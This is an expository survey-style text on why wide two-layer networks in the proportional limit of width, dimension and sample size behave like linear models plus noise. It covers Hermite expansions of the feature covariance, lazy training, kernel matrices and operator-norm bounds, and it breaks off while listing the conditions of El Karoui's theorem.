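# Why wide two-layer networks behave like linear models when width, input dimension and sample size grow together

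## Two-layer networks, their kernels and the proportional limit

A two-layer neural network takes a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation, and adds up the results with a second set of weights. The activation lets the network represent nonlinear relationships, but it helps very little in one well-studied setting, where the network's width, the input dimension and the number of training examples are all large and of comparable size, and the first set of weights stays at or near its random starting values. The network then predicts about as well as a linear model working from noisy features.

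The result rests on an approximation to one matrix. Let w_1, …, w_N be the weight vectors of the N neurons, each of length one, and stack them as the rows of a matrix W. Let x be a random input with d coordinates and squared length near d, and write σ for the activation. The feature covariance U is the N×N matrix whose entry U_ij is the average, over inputs, of σ(⟨w_i,x⟩)σ(⟨w_j,x⟩). The average is uncentred, so the neurons' means stay in. When N and d are large and comparable,

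U ≈ μ_1² WWᵀ + μ_*² I + a few rank-one terms.

Here μ_1 measures the linear part of the activation and μ_*² the share of its variance that is not linear; both come from expanding σ in Hermite polynomials. WWᵀ is the matrix of inner products ⟨w_i,w_j⟩, and I is the identity matrix. A rank-one term acts along a single direction. The main one is μ_0² 11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones, and it appears when the activation has a non-zero mean μ_0. The survey *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) gives the formula, but the printed version omits the square on μ_* and a factor 1/d that the survey's longer weight vectors require. *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (Hu and Lu, 2020) proves a version for Gaussian inputs, smooth odd activations and nearly orthonormal weight vectors.

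Suppose the neurons have output weights a = (a_1, …, a_N). The mean square of the output Σ a_i σ(⟨w_i,x⟩) is aᵀUa, which the approximation reduces to μ_1²‖Wᵀa‖² + μ_*²‖a‖², apart from rank-one terms. If the input coordinates are uncorrelated with unit variance, μ_1²‖Wᵀa‖² is the mean square of a linear function of x. The remainder, μ_*²‖a‖², equals the contribution of independent noise with variance μ_*² in every neuron. It depends only on the length of a, so no choice of output weights can turn it into a useful nonlinear function. According to Bartlett and colleagues, the nonlinear part of the target therefore stays in the test error in full and also acts on the fit like extra label noise.

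### The network and its kernel

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as the map from x to σ(⟨w,x⟩ + b), with a weight vector w and a bias b. The theory here usually drops the bias, and the two-layer network is then

f(x) = (α/√N) Σ_i a_i σ(⟨w_i,x⟩),

where the number α sets the scale of the output. In the random features model the w_i are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the a_i. According to *Anisotropic local law for non-separable sample covariance matrices* (2026), Rahimi and Recht introduced this model as a cheap approximation to kernel methods.

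The connection with kernels takes a few lines of algebra. Set α = 1, let φ(x) be the vector with entries σ(⟨w_i,x⟩)/√N, and let Φ be the n×N matrix whose rows are φ(x_1), …, φ(x_n) for the n training inputs. Ridge regression chooses a to minimise

(1/n)‖y − Φa‖² + λ‖a‖²,

where y holds the training labels and λ > 0 penalises large weights. The minimiser is a = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y, so the prediction at a new input x is

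f̂(x) = k_N(x)ᵀ (K_N + nλI)⁻¹ y,

with K_N = ΦΦᵀ and k_N(x) the vector of inner products ⟨φ(x),φ(x_i)⟩. The features now enter only through inner products. A function that assigns such an inner product to each pair of inputs is a kernel, and its values on the training set form the kernel matrix.

Kernel ridge regression is defined directly from the kernel, without reference to features. It minimises the average squared error plus λ times the function's squared norm, where the kernel determines the norm. For the random features model, that norm is the length of the shortest vector a that produces the function. As λ tends to zero, the solution becomes the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the smallest-norm function that fits every training label exactly. The prediction formula holds with λ = 0 if the kernel matrix is invertible.

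The fitted values at the training inputs are K_N(K_N + nλI)⁻¹y, so the kernel matrix determines which patterns in the labels the model fits. The component of y along an eigenvector of K_N with eigenvalue s is multiplied by s/(s + nλ), so the fit reproduces patterns with large eigenvalues and shrinks those with small ones. If a kernel matrix is a linear part plus cI, then c adds to nλ and acts as a ridge penalty, even when λ is zero. Bartlett and colleagues observe that minimum-norm interpolation with a linear-plus-identity kernel is ridge regression on the raw inputs.

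### Lazy training

Random features are linear in the trained weights, so for them the kernel description is exact. A network that also trains its first layer is not linear in its parameters, and it needs a further argument. Collect all parameters in a vector θ, with starting value θ_0, and expand to first order in the displacement δ = θ − θ_0:

f(x; θ_0 + δ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ⟨δ, ∇f(x; θ_0)⟩,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side can be as nonlinear in x as the network itself, but it is linear in δ. Fitting δ is therefore linear regression with features ∇f(x; θ_0), and the matching kernel is the inner product of these gradients at two inputs. This is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced.

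Under gradient descent with very small steps on the loss (1/2n)‖y − u‖², where u is the vector of predictions on the training inputs, the linearised model obeys

du/dt = (1/n) K (y − u),

with K the tangent kernel matrix at the start. If K is invertible, the predictions converge to the labels, and the parameters converge to the interpolating solution nearest to θ_0. That is again minimum-norm interpolation, applied to the labels minus the network's initial output.

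In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) write out the expansion for a two-layer network, which has two groups of terms. In one group, changes in the output weights multiply the random features σ(⟨w_i,x⟩). In the other, changes in the first-layer weights multiply σ′(⟨w_i,x⟩)x, the derivative of the activation times the input.

The name for the regime in which this expansion suffices comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Any smooth model follows its linearisation for a short while. Training is lazy if the two paths stay close until the algorithm stops. For squared loss, a sufficient condition is that

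(distance from the initial output to the target) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than one, with the derivatives taken in the parameters at the start. Multiplying the model by a large constant shrinks this quantity, as long as the initial output stays bounded. Laziness thus comes from the scale of the output, and width matters through its effect on that scale. For two-layer networks with mean-zero initial neurons, Chizat and colleagues bound the quantity by a multiple of 1/√N + 1/(α√N). With α = 1 the bound vanishes as the network widens. With α = 1/√N it does not, and the wide network follows a different, "mean-field" dynamics in which the first-layer weights really move.

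That bound does not account for the growth of d and n. Bartlett and colleagues include it for networks with a trained first layer and output weights fixed at ±1. Their theorem assumes n ≥ d and requires α to exceed a constant times √(n²/(Nd)). If the initial output is not zero, α/(1+α) must exceed that threshold instead. When N, d and n grow in proportion, the threshold approaches a constant, so growth alone does not ensure that the condition holds. A large enough α does if the initial output is zero, which one can arrange by pairing neurons that have equal weight vectors and opposite output signs. The gap between the trained network and its linearisation on test data then shrinks like 1/α.

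Lazy training hurts performance in practice. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks in 100 dimensions on a target built from three neurons. Test error rose with the scale of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. Commonly used convolutional networks for images also did worse when trained lazily, so a theory of lazy networks explains little about why the best networks work.

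### Two ways of growing a network

The older limit keeps the data fixed and lets only the width grow. Jacot and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel, which is random at the start of training, then converges to a deterministic function of its two inputs. This function depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights, and in the limit it stays constant throughout training. For random features, each entry of K_N is an average over N independent neurons, so it converges to its expectation by the law of large numbers. Since n is fixed, the matrix has a fixed number of entries, n², and therefore converges as a whole.

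The limiting kernel is still nonlinear in the inputs. If all inputs have length √d, the limiting random features kernel depends on two inputs x and x′ only through q = ⟨x,x′⟩/d, so it equals H(q) for some function H, which is curved unless the activation is linear. In a fixed dimension, pairs of inputs lie at all angles, so q ranges from −1 to 1. The curvature of H then matters, and with enough samples kernel regression can use it to recover nonlinear targets.

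In the proportional limit, d, N and n all tend to infinity while N/d and n/d stay fixed. Two independent inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, with q of order 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1000. The off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are therefore values of H near q = 0, where H is close to its tangent line, H(0) + H′(0)q. The diagonal entries are H(1), which exceeds the tangent line's value at q = 1 by H(1) − H(0) − H′(0). Adding this multiple of the identity corrects the diagonal. A theorem of El Karoui extends this entry-by-entry approximation to the whole matrix.

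Counting coefficients leads to the same conclusion. A linear function of 1000 variables has 1000 coefficients, and a few thousand samples provide a good deal of information about them. A general quadratic form in those variables has 500,500 coefficients, far more than the samples or the neurons could determine.

The limit approximates networks of modest size well. Hu and Lu simulated ridge regression with the ReLU activation, max(x,0), and classification with tanh, at d = 200, n = 600 and a range of widths. In both cases the training and test errors nearly matched those of a model that replaces the features with a linear map of the input plus Gaussian noise. The ReLU simulation is evidence that this equivalence extends beyond their theorem, which covers only odd activations.

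### Three matrices that are easy to confuse

Statements that "the kernel becomes linear" can refer to different matrices, and they are not true of all of them.

| Matrix | Size | Entry (i, j) | Average over | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature covariance U | N × N | mean of σ(⟨w_i,x⟩)σ(⟨w_j,x⟩) | inputs x | weights |
| Expected kernel matrix K | n × n | mean of σ(⟨w,x_i⟩)σ(⟨w,x_j⟩) | random weights w | training inputs |
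| Empirical conjugate kernel K_N | n × n | mean of σ(⟨w_k,x_i⟩)σ(⟨w_k,x_j⟩) | the N neurons present | weights and training inputs |

K_N determines the fit to the training data, U determines the size of the output on new data, and K is the limit of K_N as the number of neurons goes to infinity.

U and K are close relatives because a neuron depends on its weights and its input only through ⟨w,x⟩, so the two can exchange roles. Let the weights be uniform on the unit sphere and the inputs uniform on the sphere of radius √d. Then, as Bartlett and colleagues point out, U_ij = H(⟨w_i,w_j⟩) and K_ij = H(⟨x_i,x_j⟩/d) with the same function H. One theorem about applying a function to the entries of a matrix of inner products therefore covers both, and the counterpart of the opening formula, with X the n×d matrix of training inputs, is

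K ≈ μ_1² XXᵀ/d + μ_*² I + a few rank-one terms.

The exact match needs these particular distributions, but Bartlett and colleagues regard it as a convenience in the calculations and not as essential.

K_N does not have this form in the proportional limit. Its rank is at most N, so with fewer neurons than samples it has zero eigenvalues, whereas a positive semidefinite linear part plus μ_*² I has no eigenvalue below μ_*². With more neurons than samples the rank argument no longer applies, but K_N still differs noticeably from K until N is much larger than n.

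### When two large matrices are close

In the approximations for U and K, ≈ means that the operator norm of the error matrix tends to zero as the matrices grow. The operator norm ‖M‖, which Petersen and Zech call the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and is never smaller than the operator norm. Convergence in operator norm is the useful sense of ≈ because changing a symmetric matrix by ε in this norm moves each eigenvalue by at most ε, and changing U by ε changes aᵀUa by at most ε‖a‖².

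Small entries do not guarantee a small operator norm. A 1000×1000 matrix with every entry equal to 0.001 maps the vector of ones to itself, so its operator norm is 1. Its Frobenius norm is also 1, the square root of a million times 0.000001. If the entries are given independent random signs, the Frobenius norm is still 1, but the operator norm drops to about 0.06 because the contributions to each coordinate largely cancel.

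Both patterns appear in the error from replacing H with a tangent line. With 1000 neurons in 1000 dimensions, the squares ⟨w_i,w_j⟩² average 0.001 off the diagonal and are never negative, so they resemble the matrix of equal entries. For Gaussian inputs they contribute a rank-one term that does not vanish. Cubic terms are smaller, of order N^(−3/2) per entry, or about 0.00003 here. A million entries of that size have a Frobenius norm of about 0.03, and the operator norm is at most that large. Hu and Lu bound their remainder in the same way. Their odd activation removes the quadratic term, and the Frobenius norm of the rest falls like 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors.

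## Expanding the feature covariance in Hermite polynomials

The coefficients μ_0², μ_1² and μ_*² come from an exact series for U. Suppose x has independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Since each w_i has length one, ⟨w_i,x⟩ is a standard Gaussian variable, and ⟨w_i,x⟩ and ⟨w_j,x⟩ have correlation ⟨w_i,w_j⟩. The entry U_ij therefore depends on the weights only through this correlation, and expanding the activation in Hermite polynomials makes the dependence explicit.

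### Hermite polynomials

The plain powers 1, z, z², … overlap under a Gaussian. If G is a standard Gaussian variable, the average of G·G³ is 3, so part of what z³ describes is really a linear trend. Hermite polynomials remove the overlap. He_k is the polynomial of degree k, with leading coefficient one, that is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree, which means that the average of their product at G is zero. The first five are

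He_0 = 1, He_1 = z, He_2 = z² − 1, He_3 = z³ − 3z, He_4 = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

The average of He_k(G)² is k!, so the polynomials h_k = He_k/√k! are orthonormal. The activation then has the expansion

σ(z) = Σ_k μ_k h_k(z), with μ_k = E[σ(G)h_k(G)],

where E denotes an average and k runs from zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the one condition for this, that σ(G)² has a finite average. Kinks and jumps do no harm. Cutting the series off at some degree leaves the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error under the Gaussian.

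Orthonormality also gives E[σ(G)²] = Σ μ_k², so nobody needs the higher coefficients one by one to find μ_*². Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, define it by subtraction:

μ_0 = E[σ(G)], μ_1 = E[Gσ(G)], μ_*² = E[σ(G)²] − μ_0² − μ_1².

Conventions for the coefficients differ between papers. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), for instance, uses E[σ(G)He_k(G)], and dividing the square of this coefficient by k! gives μ_k².

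### The power series for U

The derivation starts from a standard identity that generates all Hermite polynomials at once:

exp(tz − t²/2) = Σ_k t^k He_k(z)/k!.

Let G and G′ be standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ. Take the left-hand side at z = G, multiply it by the same expression with s in place of t and G′ in place of G, and average. The sum tG + sG′ is Gaussian with variance t² + s² + 2ρst, and the average of exp(Y) for a Gaussian Y of mean zero is exp(Var(Y)/2). The terms in t² and s² cancel, which leaves

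E[exp(tG − t²/2) exp(sG′ − s²/2)] = exp(ρst) = Σ_k ρ^k s^k t^k/k!.

Only equal powers of s and t appear on the right. Comparing coefficients on the two sides gives

E[h_l(G)h_k(G′)] = ρ^k if l = k, and 0 otherwise.

Now insert the expansion of σ for both neurons. All products of different degrees average to zero, and with ρ = ⟨w_i,w_j⟩ the result is

U_ij = Σ_k μ_k² ⟨w_i,w_j⟩^k.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* reaches the same series through Mehler's formula, a classical identity for Hermite polynomials. For the whole matrix it reads

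U = μ_0² 11ᵀ + μ_1² WWᵀ + μ_2² (WWᵀ)^∘2 + μ_3² (WWᵀ)^∘3 + …,

where ∘k raises each entry separately to the power k.

Each matrix in the series accounts for one degree of the network's output as a function of x. With output weights a,

aᵀUa = μ_0² (Σ a_i)² + μ_1² ‖Wᵀa‖² + μ_2² ‖M‖_F² + …, where M = Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ.

The first term is the square of the output's constant part. The second is the mean square of the linear function μ_1⟨Wᵀa,x⟩, and the third is the mean square of the quadratic function μ_2(xᵀMx − tr M)/√2, where tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries. Later terms are the mean squares of the cubic and higher-degree functions. The mean squares add because functions of different degrees are orthogonal.

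Every power has ones on its diagonal because ⟨w_i,w_i⟩ = 1, so h_k(⟨w_i,x⟩) has mean square one at every degree. Off the diagonal, random weight vectors have inner products of order 1/√d, so the entries of the k-th power have order d^(−k/2). From the second power on, the matrices therefore look increasingly like the identity. Replacing each of them with I gives the approximation for U, in which their coefficients add up to μ_2² + μ_3² + … = μ_*². The replacement still needs a proof in operator norm.

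Mei and Montanari explain the same step in terms of the neurons. The nonlinear parts of two different neurons have covariance of order ⟨w_i,w_j⟩², or about 1/d, so they are nearly uncorrelated, and it is reasonable to expect them to behave like independent noise. The covariance of the linear parts, μ_1²⟨w_i,w_j⟩, is larger, of order 1/√d.

### ReLU, odd activations and a pure cubic

For ReLU, every average is an integral over the positive half-line. The mean is μ_0 = 1/√(2π). The linear coefficient is the average of G² over positive G, which is half of the full average, so μ_1 = 1/2. The quadratic coefficient is E[(G² − 1)max(G,0)]/√2 = 1/√(4π). The mean square E[σ(G)²] is also 1/2. Hence

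- μ_0² = 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159
- μ_1² = 0.25
- μ_2² = 1/(4π) ≈ 0.080
- μ_*² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 = (π − 2)/(4π) ≈ 0.091.

All odd coefficients after the first are zero, because max(z,0) = z/2 + |z|/2 and |z| is even. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) gives the full series, from which μ_4² = 1/(48π) ≈ 0.0066 and μ_6² = 1/(160π) ≈ 0.0020. The quadratic term makes up 88 per cent of μ_*², and the rest is spread over many higher-order terms. Because of the kink at zero, the non-zero coefficients shrink only like k^(−5/4), according to *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024).

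For two ReLU neurons whose weight vectors have inner product 0.03, a typical value for d = 1000, the constant term contributes 0.1592 to their entry of U, the linear term 0.0075 and the quadratic term 0.00007. The quartic term is about ten thousand times smaller than the quadratic one. On the diagonal, the same series sums to 0.5, and the terms beyond the linear one contribute 0.091 of that. The nonlinearity therefore affects this part of the matrix almost entirely on the diagonal.

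An odd activation, one with σ(−z) = −σ(z), has only odd-order Hermite coefficients, so the constant and quadratic terms disappear. For the error function erf, the series has the closed form U_ij = (2/π) arcsin(2⟨w_i,w_j⟩/3), and its first term gives μ_1² = 4/(3π). For tanh, integration by parts gives μ_1 = 1 − E[tanh(G)²] ≈ 0.606.

| Activation | μ_0² | μ_1² | μ_2² | μ_*² | Linear share of variance |
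|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.159 | 0.250 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 73% |
| erf | 0 | 0.424 | 0 | 0.040 | 91% |
| tanh | 0 | 0.367 | 0 | 0.027 | 93% |
| sign | 0 | 0.637 | 0 | 0.363 | 64% |
| h_3 = (z³ − 3z)/√6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

In the last row, σ = h_3, so the series has a single term, U = (WWᵀ)^∘3, and every function the network can express is orthogonal to every linear function of x. This random features model therefore cannot predict any part of a linear target, however many neurons it has. The plain cube does have a linear part, since z³ = He_3 + 3He_1, and the linear term contributes 9 of the cube's mean square of 15.

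These figures assume that ⟨w,x⟩ has variance one. Longer weight vectors push the input of tanh into its flat regions, which makes tanh less linear. For ReLU, changing the length only rescales the output, so the linear share stays at 73 per cent.

### Inputs on a sphere

Many proofs take x uniform on the sphere of radius √d instead of Gaussian. Mei and Montanari, for example, put both the inputs and the weight vectors on spheres. The variable t = ⟨w,x⟩ then has a density proportional to (1 − t²/d)^((d−3)/2) between −√d and √d, which approaches the Gaussian as d grows. The polynomials orthogonal under this density are the Gegenbauer polynomials. Written in terms of the cosine q = t/√d and scaled to equal one at q = 1, they begin

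P_0 = 1, P_1 = q, P_2 = (dq² − 1)/(d − 1).

Let B_k be the number of independent spherical harmonics of degree k, which are the polynomials of that degree on the sphere that are orthogonal to all lower degrees. There are d of degree one and about d^k/k! of degree k. The counterpart of the Gaussian identity, which Misiakiewicz and Montanari derive from the fact that projecting twice is the same as projecting once, is

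E_x[P_l(⟨w_i,x⟩/√d) P_k(⟨w_j,x⟩/√d)] = P_k(⟨w_i,w_j⟩)/B_k if l = k, and 0 otherwise.

The functions √B_k P_k are therefore orthonormal, and they converge to h_k. If μ_{k,d} are the coefficients of σ in these functions, then

U_ij = Σ_k μ_{k,d}² P_k(⟨w_i,w_j⟩),

with μ_{k,d} tending to μ_k. The diagonal of each term is again one, because P_k(1) = 1.

For inputs on the sphere, the linear term is the same as before, but the quadratic term changes. For Gaussian inputs, the squares ⟨w_i,w_j⟩² add a rank-one term to U. P_2 removes it by subtracting the average of the squares, which is 1/d for random weights. The rank-one term arises because the squared length of a Gaussian vector fluctuates around d, and the quadratic parts of all neurons rise and fall with it, whereas the length is fixed on the sphere.

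The expansion also takes advantage of symmetry. A kernel that depends only on the inner product of two points doesn't change when both points are rotated, so all spherical harmonics of degree k are eigenfunctions with the same eigenvalue, whatever the activation. For the random features kernel, that eigenvalue is μ_{k,d}²/B_k, or roughly k!μ_k²/d^k. Linear functions therefore have eigenvalues of order 1/d, and quadratic ones have eigenvalues of order 1/d².

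Calculations are also shorter on the sphere. In *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices*, Cheng and Singer (2012) need the average of a product of four degree-k polynomials, evaluated at inner products that form a closed loop through four random vectors. For vectors on the sphere, the projection identity shows almost immediately that this average is of order d^(−k). For Gaussian vectors, they use a longer expansion and obtain only a bound of order d^(−2).

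### Taylor expansions and non-smooth kernels

The power series also identifies the function H from the tangent-line argument. For weights with independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d, Misiakiewicz and Montanari write it, with q = ⟨x,x′⟩/d, in a form that is the same in every dimension:

H(q) = E[σ(G_1)σ(qG_1 + √(1 − q²) G_2)],

where G_1 and G_2 are independent standard Gaussians. The two arguments of σ have correlation q, so H(q) = Σ μ_k² q^k. The squared Hermite coefficients of σ are therefore the Taylor coefficients of H around zero. In particular H(0) = μ_0² and H′(0) = μ_1², and the diagonal correction H(1) − H(0) − H′(0) equals μ_*².

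This holds even if σ has no Taylor expansion. The sign function jumps at zero, but averaging over the weights removes the jump and gives H(q) = (2/π) arcsin q, which is smooth near q = 0. For any activation with a finite mean square, the power series converges for |q| < 1, so H has derivatives of all orders near zero.

A kernel matrix can also be built without such an average, by applying a chosen function f directly to the inner products ⟨X_i,X_j⟩ of n random vectors whose coordinates have variance 1/d. Assuming that f is smooth is then a real restriction. El Karoui's theorem covers a fixed f, for which only the behaviour near zero matters. In Cheng and Singer's summary, the kernel matrix converges to a linear kernel matrix in operator norm if f has three continuous derivatives near zero, and the distribution of its eigenvalues converges if f has two.

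Cheng and Singer allow f to change with the dimension and study the rescaled function k(z) = √d f(z/√d), whose argument √d⟨X_i,X_j⟩ is of order one. Fan and Montanari (2015), in *The Spectral Norm of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices*, point out this difference in scale. Because the nonlinearity now acts over the whole range of a Gaussian variable, its slope at zero no longer describes it. For example, h_3 has slope −3/√6 ≈ −1.22 at zero, but its linear Hermite coefficient, which is its average slope under the Gaussian, is zero.

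They expand k in polynomials that are orthonormal under the exact distribution of √d⟨X_i,X_j⟩ and that approach the h_k as d grows. Instead of derivatives, they need three conditions:

- k has mean zero and a variance that converges to some number ν
- the tail of the expansion is uniformly small for all large d
- the linear coefficient converges to some number a.

A non-zero mean would only add a rank-one matrix and a vanishing multiple of the identity. With the diagonal set to zero, and with n/d fixed, the eigenvalue distribution then converges to a deterministic limit. If m(z) is the average of 1/(s − z) over the eigenvalues s, for complex z with positive imaginary part, the limit solves

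−1/m = z + a(1 − 1/(1 + a(n/d)m)) + (ν − a²)(n/d)m.

All degrees above one enter only through their total variance ν − a², just as they enter the approximation for U only through μ_*².

The proof uses the orthogonal expansion to replace the non-smooth function k with a polynomial, which can be Taylor expanded. A polynomial of high enough degree suffices because changing k by a mean squared error of ε changes m(z) by at most a constant times √ε. For the sign kernel, ν = 1 and a = √(2/π). Cheng and Singer also tested the unbounded even function |z|^(−1/4) minus its mean, for which a = 0, on 4000 vectors in 2000 dimensions. The eigenvalue distribution was close to a semicircle, consistent with the theorem. If f is fixed and has one continuous derivative at zero, the theorem gives ν = a² = f′(0)², so the linear part alone determines the limit. El Karoui's result for the eigenvalue distribution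 requires one more derivative.

Here the higher degrees contribute noise rather than a multiple of the identity. Fan and Montanari show that the limiting spectrum combines the spectrum of the linear part with that of an independent symmetric noise matrix, whose eigenvalues follow a semicircle of radius 2√((ν − a²)n/d). In this scaling the off-diagonal entries have size 1/√d at every degree, which is large enough to affect the spectrum. In U the degree-k off-diagonal entries have size d^(−k/2), because averaging over inputs turns a degree-k polynomial into a k-th power.

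An eigenvalue distribution also doesn't rule out a few stray eigenvalues, which are enough to prevent convergence in operator norm. For odd, continuously differentiable k whose slope grows at most exponentially, Fan and Montanari prove that the operator norm converges to the edge of the limiting distribution, so there are no stray eigenvalues. Polynomials with a non-zero quadratic coefficient μ_2 can produce outliers. The matrix then contains an extra part of rank at most two, with eigenvalues near ±μ_2(n/d)√((E[ξ⁴] − 1)/2), where ξ is a coordinate rescaled to variance one. In a simulation with k = h_2 + h_3 and 10,000 vectors in 1000 dimensions, two eigenvalues lay clearly outside the semicircle. The factor E[ξ⁴] − 1 is the variance of ξ², so it measures how much the lengths of the vectors fluctuate. It is zero when every rescaled coordinate is 1 or −1, since all the vectors then have the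 same length.

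## Why only the linear term and the identity survive in operator norm

Approximating the exact series for U discards the off-diagonal entries ⟨w_i,w_j⟩^k of every power k ≥ 2. A proof must show that, apart from a rank-one term, these entries form a matrix of small operator norm. A bound on the Frobenius norm is enough for k ≥ 3, but not for k = 2, where the matrix left after subtracting the rank-one term has small operator norm only because its positive and negative entries cancel.

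### Cubes and higher powers

Write ρ_ij = ⟨w_i,w_j⟩ for the overlap of two weight vectors. If the vectors are independent and uniform on the unit sphere, then for i ≠ j

E[ρ_ij²] = 1/d, E[ρ_ij⁴] = 3/(d(d+2)), E[ρ_ij⁶] = 15/(d(d+2)(d+4)).

Let R be the matrix of all discarded entries with k ≥ 3, so that R_ij = Σ_{k≥3} μ_k² ρ_ij^k off the diagonal and zero on it. No overlap exceeds one in absolute value, so |ρ_ij|^k ≤ |ρ_ij|³ and

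|R_ij| ≤ (μ_3² + μ_4² + …) |ρ_ij|³ ≤ μ_*² |ρ_ij|³.

There are about N² such entries. By the formula for the sixth moment, the Frobenius norm of R is typically at most

μ_*² √15 N/d^(3/2),

which falls like 1/√d in the proportional limit. The operator norm is never larger, so R vanishes. The argument requires only that μ_*² is finite, and it therefore covers activations with kinks and jumps. Hu and Lu expand in a Taylor series instead, for which they assume three bounded derivatives.

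For N = d = 1000, the cubed overlaps have a Frobenius norm of about 0.12. The earlier estimate of 0.03 was too low because it used the typical size for every overlap, and the largest overlaps dominate the average of the sixth powers.

### The squares

The squares ρ_ij² average 1/d, and subtracting this average gives

(WWᵀ)^∘2 = I + (1/d)(11ᵀ − I) + C,

where C_ij = ρ_ij² − 1/d off the diagonal and C_ii = 0. The matrix I/d vanishes as d grows, but 11ᵀ/d has operator norm N/d, which stays fixed in the proportional limit.

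The entries of C have mean zero and variance close to 2/d², so its Frobenius norm is about √2 N/d, or 1.4 for N = d = 1000. This norm doesn't shrink as N and d grow together, so the Frobenius bound used for the cubes can't show that C is negligible in operator norm.

The squared Frobenius norm of a symmetric matrix is the sum of its squared eigenvalues, however, and C has a thousand of them. If they shared the total of 2 equally, each would have size √(2/1000), or about 0.045. The true distribution is close to this even spread. Cheng and Singer show that the eigenvalues of such a matrix follow a semicircle in the limit, and the radius of a semicircle is twice the root mean square. This gives

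‖C‖ ≈ 2√2 √N/d,

or about 0.09 for N = d = 1000. When all coordinates of the vectors are ±1/√d, the result of Fan and Montanari leaves no eigenvalue outside the semicircle.

The table collects the sizes for N = d = 1000, before multiplication by the coefficients μ_k².

| Part of the series | Frobenius norm | Operator norm | As N and d grow together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant term, 11ᵀ | 1000 | 1000 | grows like N |
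| Linear term, WWᵀ | 45 | 4 | operator norm stays fixed |
| Mean of the squares, 11ᵀ/d | 1 | 1 | stays fixed |
| Centred squares, C | 1.4 | 0.09 | only the operator norm vanishes |
| Cubes off the diagonal | 0.12 | 0.01 | both vanish |

Putting the pieces together,

U = (μ_0² + μ_2²/d) 11ᵀ + μ_1² WWᵀ + μ_*² I + an error that vanishes in operator norm.

The main part of the error is μ_2² C. For ReLU, where μ_2² ≈ 0.080, this term has operator norm 0.007. According to *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025), the same split holds for the data: for normalised inputs, the entrywise square of the Gram matrix is 11ᵀ/d + I, up to an operator-norm error of order 1/√d.

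### The fourth-moment argument

A semicircle describes only the bulk of the eigenvalues, so a proof must also rule out a few large ones. El Karoui (2010), in *The Spectrum of Kernel Random Matrices*, does this by averaging the trace of C⁴, which is the sum of the fourth powers of the eigenvalues and so is at least ‖C‖⁴. If this average tends to zero, Markov's inequality implies that ‖C‖ tends to zero in probability. The same argument fails with the trace of C² because squaring gives too much weight to the many small eigenvalues.

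Written out, the trace is

tr C⁴ = Σ C_ij C_jk C_kl C_li,

with the sum over all choices of i, j, k and l. El Karoui sorts the terms by how many of the four indices differ. For weight vectors on the sphere, the calculation is short.

When all four indices differ, there are about N⁴ terms, and cancellation has to make them small. Fix w_i and w_k and average over w_j. The projection identity for Gegenbauer polynomials gives

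E[C_ij C_jk | w_i, w_k] = 2C_ik/(d(d+2)).

A typical product C_ij C_jk has size 2/d², but its average over w_j is smaller by a factor of order d. The vector w_l is independent of w_j and enters in the same way, so the average of all four factors is the mean square of that average over w_j, about 8/d⁶. The total is about 8N⁴/d⁶, which is of order 1/d² because N and d grow in proportion.

Every non-zero term with three distinct indices has the form C_ij² C_ik². These terms are squares, so they do not cancel, but there are only about 2N³ of them. Each has mean (2/d²)², so together they contribute 8N³/d⁴, which is of order 1/d. The terms with two distinct indices are fourth powers C_ij⁴ and add about 60N²/d⁴.

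For N = d = 1000 the three totals are 0.000008, 0.008 and 0.00006. The fourth root of their sum gives a bound of 0.3, about three times the true norm of 0.09. The bound falls like d^(−1/4), more slowly than the norm, which falls like d^(−1/2), but this is still enough to prove convergence.

Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar (2025), in *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices*, reach the correct rate, up to logarithmic factors, with less counting. They replace w_j in the entry C_ij by an independent copy, which changes the expected norm by at most a constant factor. Once the original vectors are fixed, the matrix is a sum of independent random matrices, one for each copy, and a standard inequality bounds the norm of such a sum in terms of its variance. The variance depends on the same average over w_j as above, which is a small multiple of C itself. The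 expected norm s = E‖C‖ therefore appears on both sides of the inequality. Up to logarithmic factors,

s ≤ constant × [√((N/d²)(s + 1)) + √(N/d²)],

and this forces s to be at most of order √N/d when N is below d². They also prove a lower bound of the same order.

The method works for every degree. The off-diagonal matrix with entries P_k(ρ_ij), where P_k is the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree k, has norm of order √(N/d^k) when N is at most of order d^k. With N proportional to d, the norm is of order one for k = 1 and vanishes for every higher degree. The linear approximation stops working when N grows like d², because the quadratic part no longer vanishes. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that Gaussian equivalence can fail for widths and sample sizes of that order.

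### El Karoui's theorem for the data

El Karoui's original result concerns the matrix built from the n training inputs, M_ij = f(⟨x_i,x_j⟩/d), and allows far more general vectors than uniform ones on a sphere. Theorem 2.1 of that paper, which writes p for the dimension d, has the following conditions:

- n and d are comparable, so that n/d and d/n both stay bounded
- the inputs are independent, and x_i = S^(1/2) y_i for a positive semidefinite matrix S whose largest eigenvalue stays bounded
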